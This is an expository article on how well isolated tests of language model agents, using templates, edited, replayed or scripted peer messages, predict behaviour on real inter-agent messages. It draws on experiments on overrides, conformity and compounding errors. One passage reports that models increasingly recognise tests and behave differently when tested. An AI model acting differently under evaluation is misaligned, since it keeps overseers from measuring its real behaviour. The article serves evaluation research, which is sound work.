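# Testing Language Model Agents Alone with Synthetic Inputs, Compared with Real Messages from Other Agents

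## How agents are tested alone and what they receive in use

A language model agent is a language model with a role, a set of instructions and often some tools, such as a search engine or a database connection. It is run by ordinary software, which developers call the harness, that assembles the model's input, reads its output and acts on it. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) put the harness of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, at more than 196,000 lines of code. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a task, and other agents write much of what each one reads. The upstream agent writes a message, the receiver is the agent under test that gets it, and a handoff is the transfer of one message between them.

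Developers arrange handoffs in a few common ways. In a sequential workflow, each agent works on the previous agent's output. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the example of research, outline, draft, edit and format. In a hierarchical workflow, a manager agent splits up the task, assigns the pieces to workers and combines their results. In a flat workflow, agents of equal standing debate or vote. The smallest arrangement, two agents with one handoff, also occurs in practice. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran AFlow, a program that searches automatically for good agent arrangements, on two question-answering benchmarks. Both searches ended with one agent to generate an answer and another to finalise it. They also examined AgentPrune, which puts five agents in a star with four links, and GPTSwarm, whose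 four agents vote, and treated every link as the same basic kind of handoff. This doesn't account for agents that can receive several messages at once, such as one at the centre of a star or one that counts votes. Three wrong messages that agree may affect such an agent differently from one.

### A drafting agent and a reviewing agent

One question from those experiments, used here as a running example, is when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa. A drafting agent sends its answer and reasoning to a reviewing agent, which also has source documents. These list Birmingham wins in a league match on 20 March 2005 and a League Cup match on 1 December 2010. The correct answer is therefore the 2010 date, but the drafting agent answered 20 March 2005.

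The reviewing agent ran on deepseek-v3.2. Without the draft, it found both dates and picked the later one. With the draft in its prompt, it quoted the passage on the 2005 league win, left out the cup win, and answered 20 March 2005. This is an override, meaning that the receiver answers correctly without the message but wrongly with it.

An isolated test runs the receiving agent without the other agents. The tester fixes the agent's instructions, context (here the source documents) and incoming message, then runs the agent and checks its output against a known answer. Roitman describes unit tests for agents in the same terms.

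The prompt that Gong and colleagues used for the Birmingham question contains, in order, instructions, the documents, the question, and separate fields for the upstream agent's reasoning and answer. In one run, the drafting agent's text fills both fields. In the comparison run, both fields contain "N/A" and the rest of the prompt stays the same, so a systematic difference in the answers has to come from the message. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. They counted a question as one the receiver can solve alone only if it answered correctly in at least two of three runs without the message.

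Tests built this way include small choices of wording. The form for database questions includes a warning that the draft may be wrong. The form for HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from several documents, includes only a request that the receiver review its answer in light of all the available information. A result from either form describes the receiver only under that wording.

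### Testing the code and testing the model

Many tests that developers call unit tests replace the language model with a mock. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a paper from BMW and Amazon Web Services, defines a mock as an object that has the same interface and possible return values as the model but never calls a model. The harness sends its prompt to the mock and receives a reply that the tester wrote in advance.

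Roitman gives an example test for a critic agent that checks medical recommendations. The test sends the critic a recommendation to give 20 units of insulin immediately to a patient whose glucose is 85 mg/dL, then checks that the verdict is "REJECT" and that the reason mentions dosage. But the model behind the critic is a mock whose whole reply is "REJECT: dosage exceeds safe limit", so the test would pass with any input, provided the harness passes the text along without inspecting it. The test usefully checks that the harness splits the reply into a verdict and a reason and puts each in the right field. It doesn't show how a model reads an unsafe recommendation, so the function's name, `test_critic_rejects_unsafe_recommendation`, is misleading. Roitman's list of principles has the same problem. It advises developers to mock the model and, a few lines later, to verify that the agent refuses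 unsafe requests, which a canned reply cannot do.

Another listing in the same book moves the mock one place upstream, which makes it a very different test. A mock worker sends a fact-checking critic a single sentence with a made-up citation, and the test passes if the critic rejects it. If a real model runs the critic, this is an isolated test of the critic with a synthetic message, meaning one that somebody wrote for the test.

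A test can also switch from scripted to real model output partway through. Kohl and colleagues describe a test of an assistant for drivers in which a mock scripts the greeting, the calls to the diagnostic tools and the report that the car is fine. The real model then handles the driver's request for winter tyres, and the test checks whether the agent called the booking tool with the right appointment. The model generates its own responses from that point, but they follow a conversation history it did not write. Kohl and colleagues also warn that an integration test in which every component is a mock gives little insight into the integration.

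LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, separates three approaches in its documentation: unit tests with in-memory fakes, integration tests with real network calls, and evaluations that grade the agent's sequence of steps. An isolated test that sends a fixed message to a real receiving agent does not fit neatly into any of them, because it calls a real model but involves no other agent.

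Code tests still matter for handoffs, because a harness can garble or drop a message before any model reads it. Xiong and colleagues measured how well ten widely used agent systems test the part of the harness that depends on model output. On average, the existing tests ran 44% of its lines. The researchers then used tools to plant small faults in this code, and the tests caught 33.6% of them. The share caught ranged from 70.9% for the coding agent Kimi Code to 3.6% for RD-Agent, a multi-agent system for data-driven research. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), which covers 157 open-source agent projects, reports that tests for boundary cases, adversarial input and multi-step tool failures remain rare. Better code tests would not solve the Birmingham problem, because a system whose tests catch every planted fault could still have a reviewing agent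 that copies every wrong draft.

### Why developers test in isolation

Running the whole system for every test would provide realistic input, but developers avoid it partly because of the cost. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) evaluates a system that routes requests among a company's agents, and describes testing with hundreds of production agents as prohibitively expensive and difficult to control. The evaluation instead uses mock agents, each of which makes a single model call with a prompt containing the identity of the agent it imitates, the scenario, and the correct data to provide. Mocking the model as well makes replies instant and reduces the cost further because, as Kohl and colleagues point out, it avoids cloud providers' per-token charges.

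A live system also rarely does the same thing twice. Roitman notes that model outputs vary even at temperature zero because of floating-point differences between machines. If the draft changes from run to run, a change in the reviewing agent's answer could come from either agent. Freezing the message removes the variation in the draft, but the reviewing agent's answers can still vary. Gong and colleagues made 11,250 calls to run every question three times on each of five receivers without a message. In more than 96% of cases, a single run and the majority of three runs gave the same verdict on whether the receiver could solve the question.

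Synthetic inputs also help test cases that seldom come up. On one benchmark, the drafting agent was wrong on only 16 of 120 questions, so a developer who waits for errors that nobody planted will learn little about how the reviewing agent handles them. Rewriting the 104 correct drafts to reach a wrong conclusion gives a much larger sample of errors.

The last reason for testing agents alone is that it makes faults easier to trace. When a live run returns the 2005 date, the fault could lie with the drafting agent, the reviewing agent or the harness. Roitman suggests measuring an agent's contribution by scoring the system, scoring it again with a default version of that agent, and taking the difference. This requires more runs of the full system for each agent, whereas an isolated test involves only one agent. In the Birmingham case, the drafting agent made the first mistake, but the reviewing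 agent had the documents to correct it, and the run without the draft shows that it could.

### From a template to a live run

Testing an agent alone removes the real exchange between agents, so testers replace it with substitutes that vary in realism. The crudest is a template, a fixed sentence with a slot for the answer. A model can also write a synthetic message to the tester's specifications. An edited message is text from an upstream agent that the tester has changed in a controlled way, for example by reversing its conclusion. A replayed message is text from an upstream agent that the tester recorded and later shows to the receiver unchanged. In a live run, the most realistic option, the agents produce and answer the messages themselves.

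Here is the wrong date at three of these levels. The wording is illustrative; the date is the one that the drafting agent gave.

| Input | What the reviewing agent reads |
|---|---|
| Template | "Another agent's answer: 20 March 2005." |
| Model-written | "I have checked the full record of meetings between the two clubs. Birmingham City's most recent win over Aston Villa came on 20 March 2005, and they have not beaten Villa in any competition since." |
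| Replayed | "The passage on results between the clubs gives 20 March 2005 as Birmingham's last league win over Villa, 2–0 at St Andrew's. The question asks when Birmingham last beat Villa. Initial answer: 20 March 2005." |

A tester who records only the answer in each message would count all three as the same test. The template has no reasoning, so the reviewing agent can only accept the date or look it up. The model-written message is longer and more confident, but the source documents contradict one of its claims, since Birmingham won again in 2010. A reviewing agent that catches this has good reason to distrust the rest. In the replayed message, every statement is true until the last line. The mistake comes from ignoring the word "league", and it is based on a passage that the reviewing agent also has, so looking up the quotation confirms it. That probably makes this mistake the hardest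 of the three to catch.

The template is also shorter than real drafts. It has about forty characters, while the drafts that Gong and colleagues collected averaged 649 characters on the benchmark with the Birmingham question and 1,241 on HotpotQA. Their edited messages stayed within about 5% of the original length on four of the five benchmarks but were 26% shorter on HotpotQA. Editing can preserve the format and most of the facts of a real draft. But the editor still writes the argument for the new conclusion, and the drafting agent might never have made that mistake.

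Model-written messages can also contain fewer errors than real ones. The mock agents in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* hold the correct data, return only what the request asks for, and politely refuse requests outside their scope. This is useful for testing whether requests reach the right agent, but a mock agent that works as designed will never return a plausible but wrong date.

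Even an exact replay of a recorded message in a fresh prompt leaves out the surrounding history and any chance to reply. In a live run, the reviewing agent may already have approved five good drafts from the same sender, or it may be able to send the draft back with a question.

The question is how well an agent's behaviour with messages written or altered for a test predicts its behaviour with the messages it receives in use. Results from Gong and colleagues give some reason to doubt that injected errors can stand in for natural ones. They compared natural errors with wrong conclusions they had injected, and tested whether asking the receiver to reason step by step would help. On HotpotQA, this cut deepseek-v3.2's override rate on injected errors from 45% to 9% but barely changed the rate on natural ones. A developer who had tried the remedy only on injected errors would have thought the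 problem nearly solved. On a second benchmark, however, another model's overrides (kimi-k2.6) fell more on natural errors than on injected ones, though no group had more than 18 questions. Whether test results carry over to use may depend on the task and the model as well as the message, so any claim that they do has to be conditional.

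## When an isolated test can predict behaviour in use

Let m be a message and s(m) the receiver's average score on it, from 0 to 1, over repeated runs, since its answers may vary. Here the score counts overrides, so lower is better. Let Q be the mix of messages in the test, meaning how often each message appears, and let P be the mix in use. The test estimates the average of s under Q, but the developer needs the average under P.

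### How far apart the two averages can be

A message that makes up 1% of the test and 5% of use adds 4% of its score to the difference between the averages. Adding up all the messages gives:

average under P − average under Q = Σ [P(m) − Q(m)] × s(m)

A message raises the difference if it is more common in use and lowers it if it is more common in the test. Since s is between 0 and 1, the difference is largest when the receiver scores 1 on every message that is more common in use and 0 on all the others. It then equals the total extra probability that P gives to the messages more common in use.

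This sum is the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two mixes give to the same set of messages. If every test message cites a source but only a third of real messages do, the distance is at least two-thirds. It is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have no message in common. The same argument works with P and Q swapped, so the two averages never differ by more than this distance.

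The bound is almost useless when messages are compared by exact wording, because two drafts from a language model rarely match word for word. The distance between a set of synthetic messages and a month of real traffic will be close to 1, which allows any difference between the receiver's average scores in the test and in use. But the receiver may treat most of those messages alike. To get a useful bound, the tester has to sort messages into types and assume that the receiver's average score on each type is the same in the test as in use. The types can then replace the individual messages in the formula.

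This invented example has two types of wrong draft. It uses only questions that the receiver answers correctly without a draft.

| Type of error in the draft | Override rate | Share of test | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 2% | 90% | 20% |
| Plausible | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| Average override rate | | 4.8% | 24.4% |

The developer would expect an override in about one in twenty wrong drafts and get one in about one in four. The share of plausible errors rises from 10% to 80%, so the distance between the two mixes of types is 0.7 and the bound allows a gap of up to 70 percentage points. The actual gap is 0.7 × 28 = 19.6 points, because the override rates for the two types are only 28 points apart. If the rates had been 5% and 6%, the same mismatch would have changed the result by 0.7 points. A test with the wrong mix can therefore still predict well if the receiver responds to every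 type in nearly the same way, but the developer has to test each type to know this.

### Repairing the estimate by reweighting

In the example, the test measured both override rates correctly but combined them in the wrong proportions. A developer who samples real drafts and finds that 80% of the errors are plausible can recombine the rates as 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%. Statisticians call this post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), which tests models on prompts in different writing styles, used it because some prompts failed to produce usable variants. The researchers sorted the prompts into ten groups by how well models did on them, then weighted each group by its share of the original dataset.

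Reweighting makes the corrected figure less precise. In a test of 100 messages, only ten have plausible errors, and those ten determine nearly all of the corrected figure. Its standard error, the typical deviation due to chance, is about 12 points. With 1,000 messages it is still about 4 points. A tester who knows roughly what real errors look like should include more of the plausible ones from the start.

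The method also requires that the relation between input and outcome be the same in both settings, and that the test cover every kind of input that occurs in use. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives these two conditions in a discussion of language models that act as judges. Messages between agents can break either condition.

Suppose that 20% of real errors are obvious, 70% are plausible, and 10% come from two upstream agents that agree on the same wrong answer. The test includes only the first two types. Those types contribute 21.4 percentage points to the override rate in use, and the missing type could add anywhere from 0 to 10. The developer can report a range of 21.4% to 31.4%, but can't narrow it by reweighting the test results, because the test has no result for the missing type. A sample of real messages would at least reveal that a type is missing.

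A difference in context is harder to notice, because the test messages can be identical to the real ones. Suppose that a reviewing agent becomes more trusting once it has approved five good drafts from the same sender, and its override rate on plausible errors rises to 50%. Its overall rate in use is then 40.4%, but reweighting still gives 24.4%. To catch this, the tester would have to include the history in the test input. Context also differs if the receiver can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI says that models have become better at recognising tests, and that this can distort their behaviour. If a synthetic message looks like a test, the receiver's score on it may not hold for a real message with the same error.

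The types can also be too broad. Step-by-step reasoning helped one of Gong and colleagues' receivers with injected errors but hardly at all with natural ones. A tester who put both kinds of error into a single type called "wrong draft" would have broken the assumption behind reweighting.

Even a correct estimate of P goes out of date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) covers 19 open-source models and 12 benchmarks, and finds that recent evaluations predict near-future performance better than older ones. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that natural shifts in what users ask are associated with worse performance after release. These papers study inputs in general and inputs from people, respectively. Inputs in a multi-agent system can shift faster, because P changes at once when a developer replaces the model behind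 the upstream agent.

### When the receiver's reply changes the next message

The argument so far assumes that P doesn't depend on the receiver. That holds when a drafting agent sends one draft to a reviewing agent and gets no reply, provided that neither keeps a memory between tasks. But if the reviewing agent can ask whether the drafting agent checked the cup matches, the drafting agent's next message will answer that question. A different reviewing agent might have approved the draft or asked about something else. P then depends on the receiver, and no fixed list of inputs can reproduce the process.

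This matters most when a developer has changed the receiver, which is often why they are testing it. Messages recorded with the old version may differ from those the new version would receive. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that specifying a mathematical distribution of inputs does not establish that future interactions will follow it, because the inputs may depend on the model's responses and the workflow. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) distinguishes a bad mix of inputs from a separate fault, in which the evaluator assesses single outputs but the developer deploys a process with many steps.

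In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how quickly a recording stops being valid, using coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. At 30% and 70% through a run, Gonuguntla rebuilt the agent's working environment and history, then let a different model continue. In a control, the original model continued from the same point. The measure was the share of remaining recorded steps that the new run matched before its first different action.

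When a larger model took over from a smaller one at the 30% point, it matched only 3.2% of the remaining steps. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, it matched 8.0%. Some of the mismatch was noise, since the smaller model matched only 27.3% of its own recording even at temperature zero. The larger model, which ran on a different software configuration, matched 73.8% of its own. Changing the model therefore explains most of the divergence when the smaller model took over, and less of it when the larger model did.

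Gonuguntla also tested whether recordings could predict the result of a switch. In five cases, either the prediction or the real outcome was a success, and the prediction was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. But five cases are very few, and the models solved at most 3% of tasks before any switch. The experiment is much stronger evidence that the recorded inputs were wrong than that they would lead developers to choose the wrong model. It also changed the model rather than a message, and the replies came from a command line. Another agent might react more strongly to a changed reply, or hardly at all.

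Reweighting could in principle correct for this by giving more weight to recorded runs that the new receiver would have been likely to produce. However, a run's weight is the product of one ratio per step, and this product can become very large over a long run. If the new receiver is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, a run of 50 steps gets a weight of about 117. The estimate then depends almost entirely on a few runs. Gonuguntla adds that a language model's actions are free text, so the old agent had almost no chance of writing most of what the new one would write. The missing-type problem therefore recurs at every step. Models that predict a whole system from tests of its parts face the same difficulty unless they include the feedback.

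### Errors that build on one another

Even without feedback, small error rates add up. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) work out the simple case in which every step succeeds independently with the same probability and no error gets corrected. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect run falls below one half at step 69. An isolated test could measure the 99% correctly and still give a developer too much confidence in the whole run.

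Feedback can make a program perform much worse. The standard result on this comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that the learner's own actions influence its later inputs. They trained programs to play several games, including a kart-racing game. An expert driver mostly stays on the track, so the demonstrations contain few views from the edge, and a learner that drifts there may make further mistakes.

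Suppose that a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and that the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. The learner's expected total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and after that mistake every remaining step, up to T of them, may go wrong. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the learner would make only Tε mistakes on average.

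*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen that closely resembles an isolated test. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training, it always receives the correct previous item (a gold input, in agent developers' terms) and errs 1% of the time. When it works from its own previous output instead, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 1.9 expected mistakes in 20 steps, compared with 0.2 when every input is correct. Over 40 steps, it gives about 6.4. These figures fit a chain in which one mistake makes every later item wrong until another mistake cancels it.

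Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), that changes where the training inputs come from. The learner acts, the expert labels the situations it reached with the correct actions, and these examples are added to the training data for the next round. How much this helps depends on whether the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, and one mistake adds at most u to the total loss even if the expert takes over afterwards. The bound on the learner's extra loss then becomes uTε. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. If it can't, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

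*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain copying can keep error growth proportional to T, even without DAgger. This holds if the training objective is suitable, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the expert. The paper also finds that T² growth is unavoidable in general when the expert acts partly at random. T²ε is therefore a worst-case figure rather than a forecast.

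A language model agent's error rate on inputs from another agent's run may not hold on inputs that the agent helped to create. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compared the histories of student and expert coding agents and found that they diverged more as a run went on, even after the student had trained to imitate the expert.

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tried the remedy on a small coding agent. The agent solved 22.9% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified after training on a teacher's successful runs, and 27.3% after training on runs that mixed its own turns with the teacher's. But a related method that used only the agent's own runs reached 23.4%, so exposure to its own mistakes doesn't explain the whole gain. The teacher's help in correcting the runs probably mattered too.

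Sinha and colleagues found more direct evidence of feedback within a single model. They gave the model a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and on each turn asked it to look up a word and add its number to a running total. They replaced the model's past answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. They scored each addition separately, so a correct addition to a wrong total still counted as correct. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of past errors rose, including in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every past answer was wrong.

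These were 2025 models reading what looked like their own errors, and a receiver may treat another agent's errors differently. The result also depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter that only had to increase by one each turn stayed correct under conditions where the running total did not.

The theorem itself does not apply here. It compares a learner's performance in the situations it trained on with its performance in those it reaches by itself, but nobody trained the receiver on the test's messages, so there is no reason to expect it to do better on them than on real ones. A test with many unusually persuasive errors can overstate the failure rate. The theorem also assumes one learner and an expert who defines the right action, while a multi-agent system has several models and often no such expert. Finally, T may be small, as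 in a system with two agents and one handoff, where errors have far fewer chances to build up than when a pair revises a document forty times.

### Whether a failure can happen, what causes it and how often it happens

One synthetic message is enough to show that a failure can occur. If a reviewing agent accepts an invented draft that contradicts the agent's own documents, it is capable of that mistake. The mix of messages in use hardly matters here, as long as such a message could plausibly reach the agent, and an attacker may send one on purpose. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, describe hand-written, synthetic and adversarial prompts as ways to stress-test known risks, but warn that they can be narrow or unrepresentative. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence about behaviour in use. If 100 messages drawn at random from the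 test mix produce no failures, the true failure rate on that mix could still be about 3%, and the result gives no information about types of message the test left out.

To show that a feature of a message causes the failure, the tester has to change that feature and keep everything else the same. Sinha and colleagues did this with the share of errors in the history, and Gong and colleagues did it by replacing the whole draft with "N/A". The same comparison can measure how much a message helps or harms the receiver. Changing only one feature is difficult in ordinary text, though. Gong and colleagues' edits also shortened the HotpotQA drafts, so length could partly explain a difference in overrides there.

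A well-controlled result also holds only under the conditions of the test. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers can learn which of two wings performs better in one airflow but not how either will perform in another.

A claim about how often a failure happens in use has the most requirements. The tester needs a sample from P, or trustworthy weights, along with the context that the receiver will have. To estimate how often a new chat model will misbehave, OpenAI takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's reply from each, has the new model write another, and measures the misbehaviour in the new replies. OpenAI says it uses real conversations because tests designed around a particular bad behaviour favour contexts where it has already occurred, so they may be a poor guide to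 its overall frequency.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. Direction is easier to predict than size, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also compares estimated rates with rates after release. For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the method's estimates were more accurate than estimates from both a set of challenging prompts and the previous model's record in most comparisons, though there were only 15.

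Replacing one reply does not remove the feedback problem, because the earlier turns of the conversation still reflect the old model's answers. A developer who applied the method to handoffs would have the same problem, because the recorded messages came from exchanges with the old receiver. After releasing the new receiver, the developer would need to record new messages and measure again.

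## Experiments with scripted peers

In a common kind of isolated test, the tester pastes one-line answers from several invented agents, called scripted peers, into the receiver's prompt. No model runs behind these peers, and nothing the receiver writes can change what they say. The tester varies how many peers there are, whether they agree, whether they are right, how sure they sound and how the prompt lays out their answers. Changing one feature at a time is easy with a list of one-line answers but hard with a real draft.

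### One trial, step by step

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) ran this kind of test on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. The Birmingham question wasn't among them, but a trial using it might offer four dates, with the correct 2010 date as (B) and the date of the 2005 league win as (C).

In the first round, the receiver sees the question and the options and must reply with one letter and a confidence from 1 to 10, in a fixed format that leaves no room for reasoning. Suppose it correctly answers (B) with a confidence of 7. The test program keeps this exchange in the conversation and adds a second message saying that other people have shared their answers to the same question. Six lines follow, each with a name and a short statement, such as "Jack (team leader): I choose (C)." The message then repeats the question and tells the receiver that it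 may keep or change its answer. If the receiver switches to (C), the trial counts as a harmful revision, meaning a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, while a change from a wrong answer to the correct one is a beneficial revision.

A program writes all six peers' messages without giving the peers the question. It looks up the correct letter, chooses each peer's answer, draws names from a list of 40, and puts the letters into stock sentences. In the all-wrong condition, all six peers give the same wrong answer, which the program picks at random. In the all-correct condition, all six give the correct answer. In the mixed condition, three peers give the correct answer and the other three each give a different wrong answer. Some trials also give one peer a job title.

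Unlike the receiver in the Birmingham handoff, the receiver here commits to an answer before it sees anyone else's. It also has no source documents, so on a factual question it can only compare the peers' answers with what it learned in training. Another difference is that the prompt describes the peers as people. This may matter little, since Gong and colleagues detected no difference in overrides when they changed the label on a real message's source.

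### Wrong groups and correct groups

The receivers gave up 15.6% of their correct answers with mixed peers and 62.9% with all-wrong peers. Correct groups had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the receivers corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. But these figures are averages over four small open-weight models, which behaved very differently from one another. The table gives the results without job titles.

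| Receiver | Correct answers lost, mixed peers | Correct answers lost, all-wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected, mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected, all-correct peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

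The average does not describe Qwen, Gemma or Mistral well. Qwen followed nearly every unanimous group, whether right or wrong, while Gemma rarely followed anyone. Correct groups affected Mistral more than wrong ones did, raising beneficial revisions by 15.5 percentage points, while wrong groups raised harmful revisions by 9.6 points.

The mixed-group baseline also favours the headline result. In that group, the correct answer already has three votes and no wrong answer has more than one. Switching to an all-correct group adds three votes for the correct answer, while switching to an all-wrong group removes those three votes and raises one wrong answer from at most one vote to six, a much bigger change. The choice of baseline probably explains most of the gap for Qwen, which had already corrected over half of its wrong answers with mixed peers and so had less room to improve.

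In a fairer baseline, the peers would favor neither the right answer nor a wrong one. Qu and colleagues ran trials in which all six peers said they were unsure, but they report only an overall revision rate of 25.3%, not separate rates for harmful and beneficial changes. Llama changed 44% of its answers in these trials even though no peer had suggested a different one, so some revision must come from hearing the question twice or from the peers' doubt.

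Qu and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The peers gave letters without reasons, which may be enough to make a receiver less confident in a correct answer but not to help it solve a question it got wrong. The questions a receiver gets wrong at first are also likely to be harder.

All-wrong groups also affected receivers that had started with a wrong answer, which switched to the group's answer in 56.8% of cases. This matters for systems that count votes, because a wrong answer rarely wins a vote unless several agents share it.

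Job titles had a small effect when only one peer had one, raising harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% with mixed peers. In a separate experiment, the number of peers with titles rose from one to five, and receivers switched to the titled peers' answer about 30 points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. However, the peers without titles always gave the opposing answer, so the number of peers opposing the titled answer fell from five to one as titles were added. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the titles from the effect of the vote count.

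### When following the group makes sense

A harmful revision can be reasonable given what the receiver knows, because only the tester knows the correct answer and a unanimous group can be good evidence. Suppose that the receiver and six peers each get a four-option question right 60% of the time, independently, and that their errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. Each of them is then 4.5 times as likely to pick the correct option as any particular wrong one. If the receiver picks one option and all six peers pick another, one peer's vote cancels the receiver's own, and five remain. The odds that the peers are right and the receiver is wrong are then 4.5⁵ to 1, or about 1,845 to 1, so the receiver would be making a serious error if it kept its answer.

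If the six peers run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, their agreement counts as one vote, and the odds are even. The receiver cannot tell from the prompts that Qu and colleagues used which of these cases it is in. In a real system, which case applies depends on which models the agents run on and what each of them has read.

Whether a group helps also depends on how often it is right. At the experiment's average rates, a receiver that answers 60% of questions correctly alone would lose 62.9% of its correct answers when a unanimous group is wrong, or 37.7 points of accuracy. When the group is right, the receiver would correct 51.5% of its wrong answers and gain 20.6 points. Gains and losses balance if the group is right about 65% of the time. This assumes that the group's errors are unrelated to the receiver's, which is unlikely on hard questions, and that a correct group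 never makes the receiver drop a correct answer. Even so, the same measured rates could describe a useful group or a harmful one, and the experiment can't show which because the tester decided how often the peers would be wrong.

The same calculation helps to judge two remedies. Asking the receiver to reason step by step cut harmful revisions under all-wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5% (these figures combine the trials with and without a job title), but it also cut beneficial revisions under all-correct peers from 52.7% to 32.5%. For a receiver that starts at 60% accuracy, the break-even point moves only from about 65% to 63%. Asking the receiver to reflect on the whole conversation before a final answer leaves the break-even point at 65%. Both prompts made the receivers less responsive to other answers without making them much better at telling good answers from bad ones. The calculation leaves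 out any accuracy that step-by-step reasoning may add before the receiver sees its peers' answers.

### Receivers that have evidence against the group

Conformity is more clearly a mistake when the receiver can check the answer. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave three much newer models the evidence they needed to reject the group's answer. Each receiver had to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered among about 500 tokens of log entries. The prompt also suggested a wrong identifier early on.

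Shehata and Li placed this task inside text from GAIA, SWE-bench and Multi-Challenge. They used the benchmark text only as background, so the SWE-bench results don't measure software repair. In some prompts, they told the receiver that one or more named models would audit its answer, but these auditors were only described in the prompt. When there were two, three or five auditors, they added that the auditors had already agreed on the wrong identifier.

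On the SWE-bench text, GPT-5.4 found the correct identifier in every trial without auditors and in 97% of trials with one auditor that had expressed no view. With two auditors that agreed on the wrong identifier, it found the correct one in 23% of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 83% in the same setup, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 100%. Claude never adopted the wrong identifier in more than 1% of trials in any arrangement of auditors, on any of the three texts.

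One strength of the scripted design is that the wrong identifier appeared in every prompt, including those without auditors, so its presence can't explain the drop. A grader model also scored the receiver's written reasoning from 1 to 5 for how many of the log facts it cited. GPT-5.4 still averaged 3.4 with two auditors, down from 4.9 without any, so in many trials it cited much of the evidence but reported the wrong identifier. In the Birmingham case, by contrast, the reviewing agent had left out the decisive passage.

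Shehata and Li also conclude that a model like GPT-5.4 has a limit of about two auditors, beyond which it abandons its own derivation. The experiment doesn't support such a limit, because the step from one auditor to two also introduced the claim that the auditors agreed on a wrong answer. No trial had a single auditor endorse that answer, and one might have been enough to sway the model. Performance also didn't steadily worsen as auditors were added. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the SWE-bench text rose from 23% with two auditors to 37% with five, though the mix of auditors changed as well. Because all of these groups were designed to be wrong, the results don't show that adding a third competent reviewer would do harm.

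Researchers who measure only accuracy can also mistake one kind of failure for another. On the Multi-Challenge text, one auditor with no stated view cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98% to 25%. The model adopted the wrong identifier in only 7% of those trials, so most of the lost accuracy did not come from agreeing with a false answer.

### Plausibility, layout, order and carrier

A scripted wrong answer can be plausible or implausible to the receiver. To measure how much this matters, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, recorded the probability that gpt-4o-mini gave to each option, then had a single scripted peer give one of those options. The receiver changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer gave the receiver's second choice, and 29% of the time when the peer gave the option to which the receiver had given the lowest probability. The receiver was more likely to change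 its answer when it was less confident in its first one.

Cho and colleagues call the probability of the peer's answer "perceived confidence", but it measures how plausible the receiver finds the answer, and the peer states no confidence. The result suggests a problem with picking wrong answers at random, as Qu and colleagues did. Agents that run on similar models probably find similar wrong answers plausible, so real errors may be more persuasive than random ones. If so, a script with random errors would understate the danger. Descriptions of the peer made less difference. A peer described as having a graduate degree changed 51% of answers, and one described as having only a high school diploma changed 46%.

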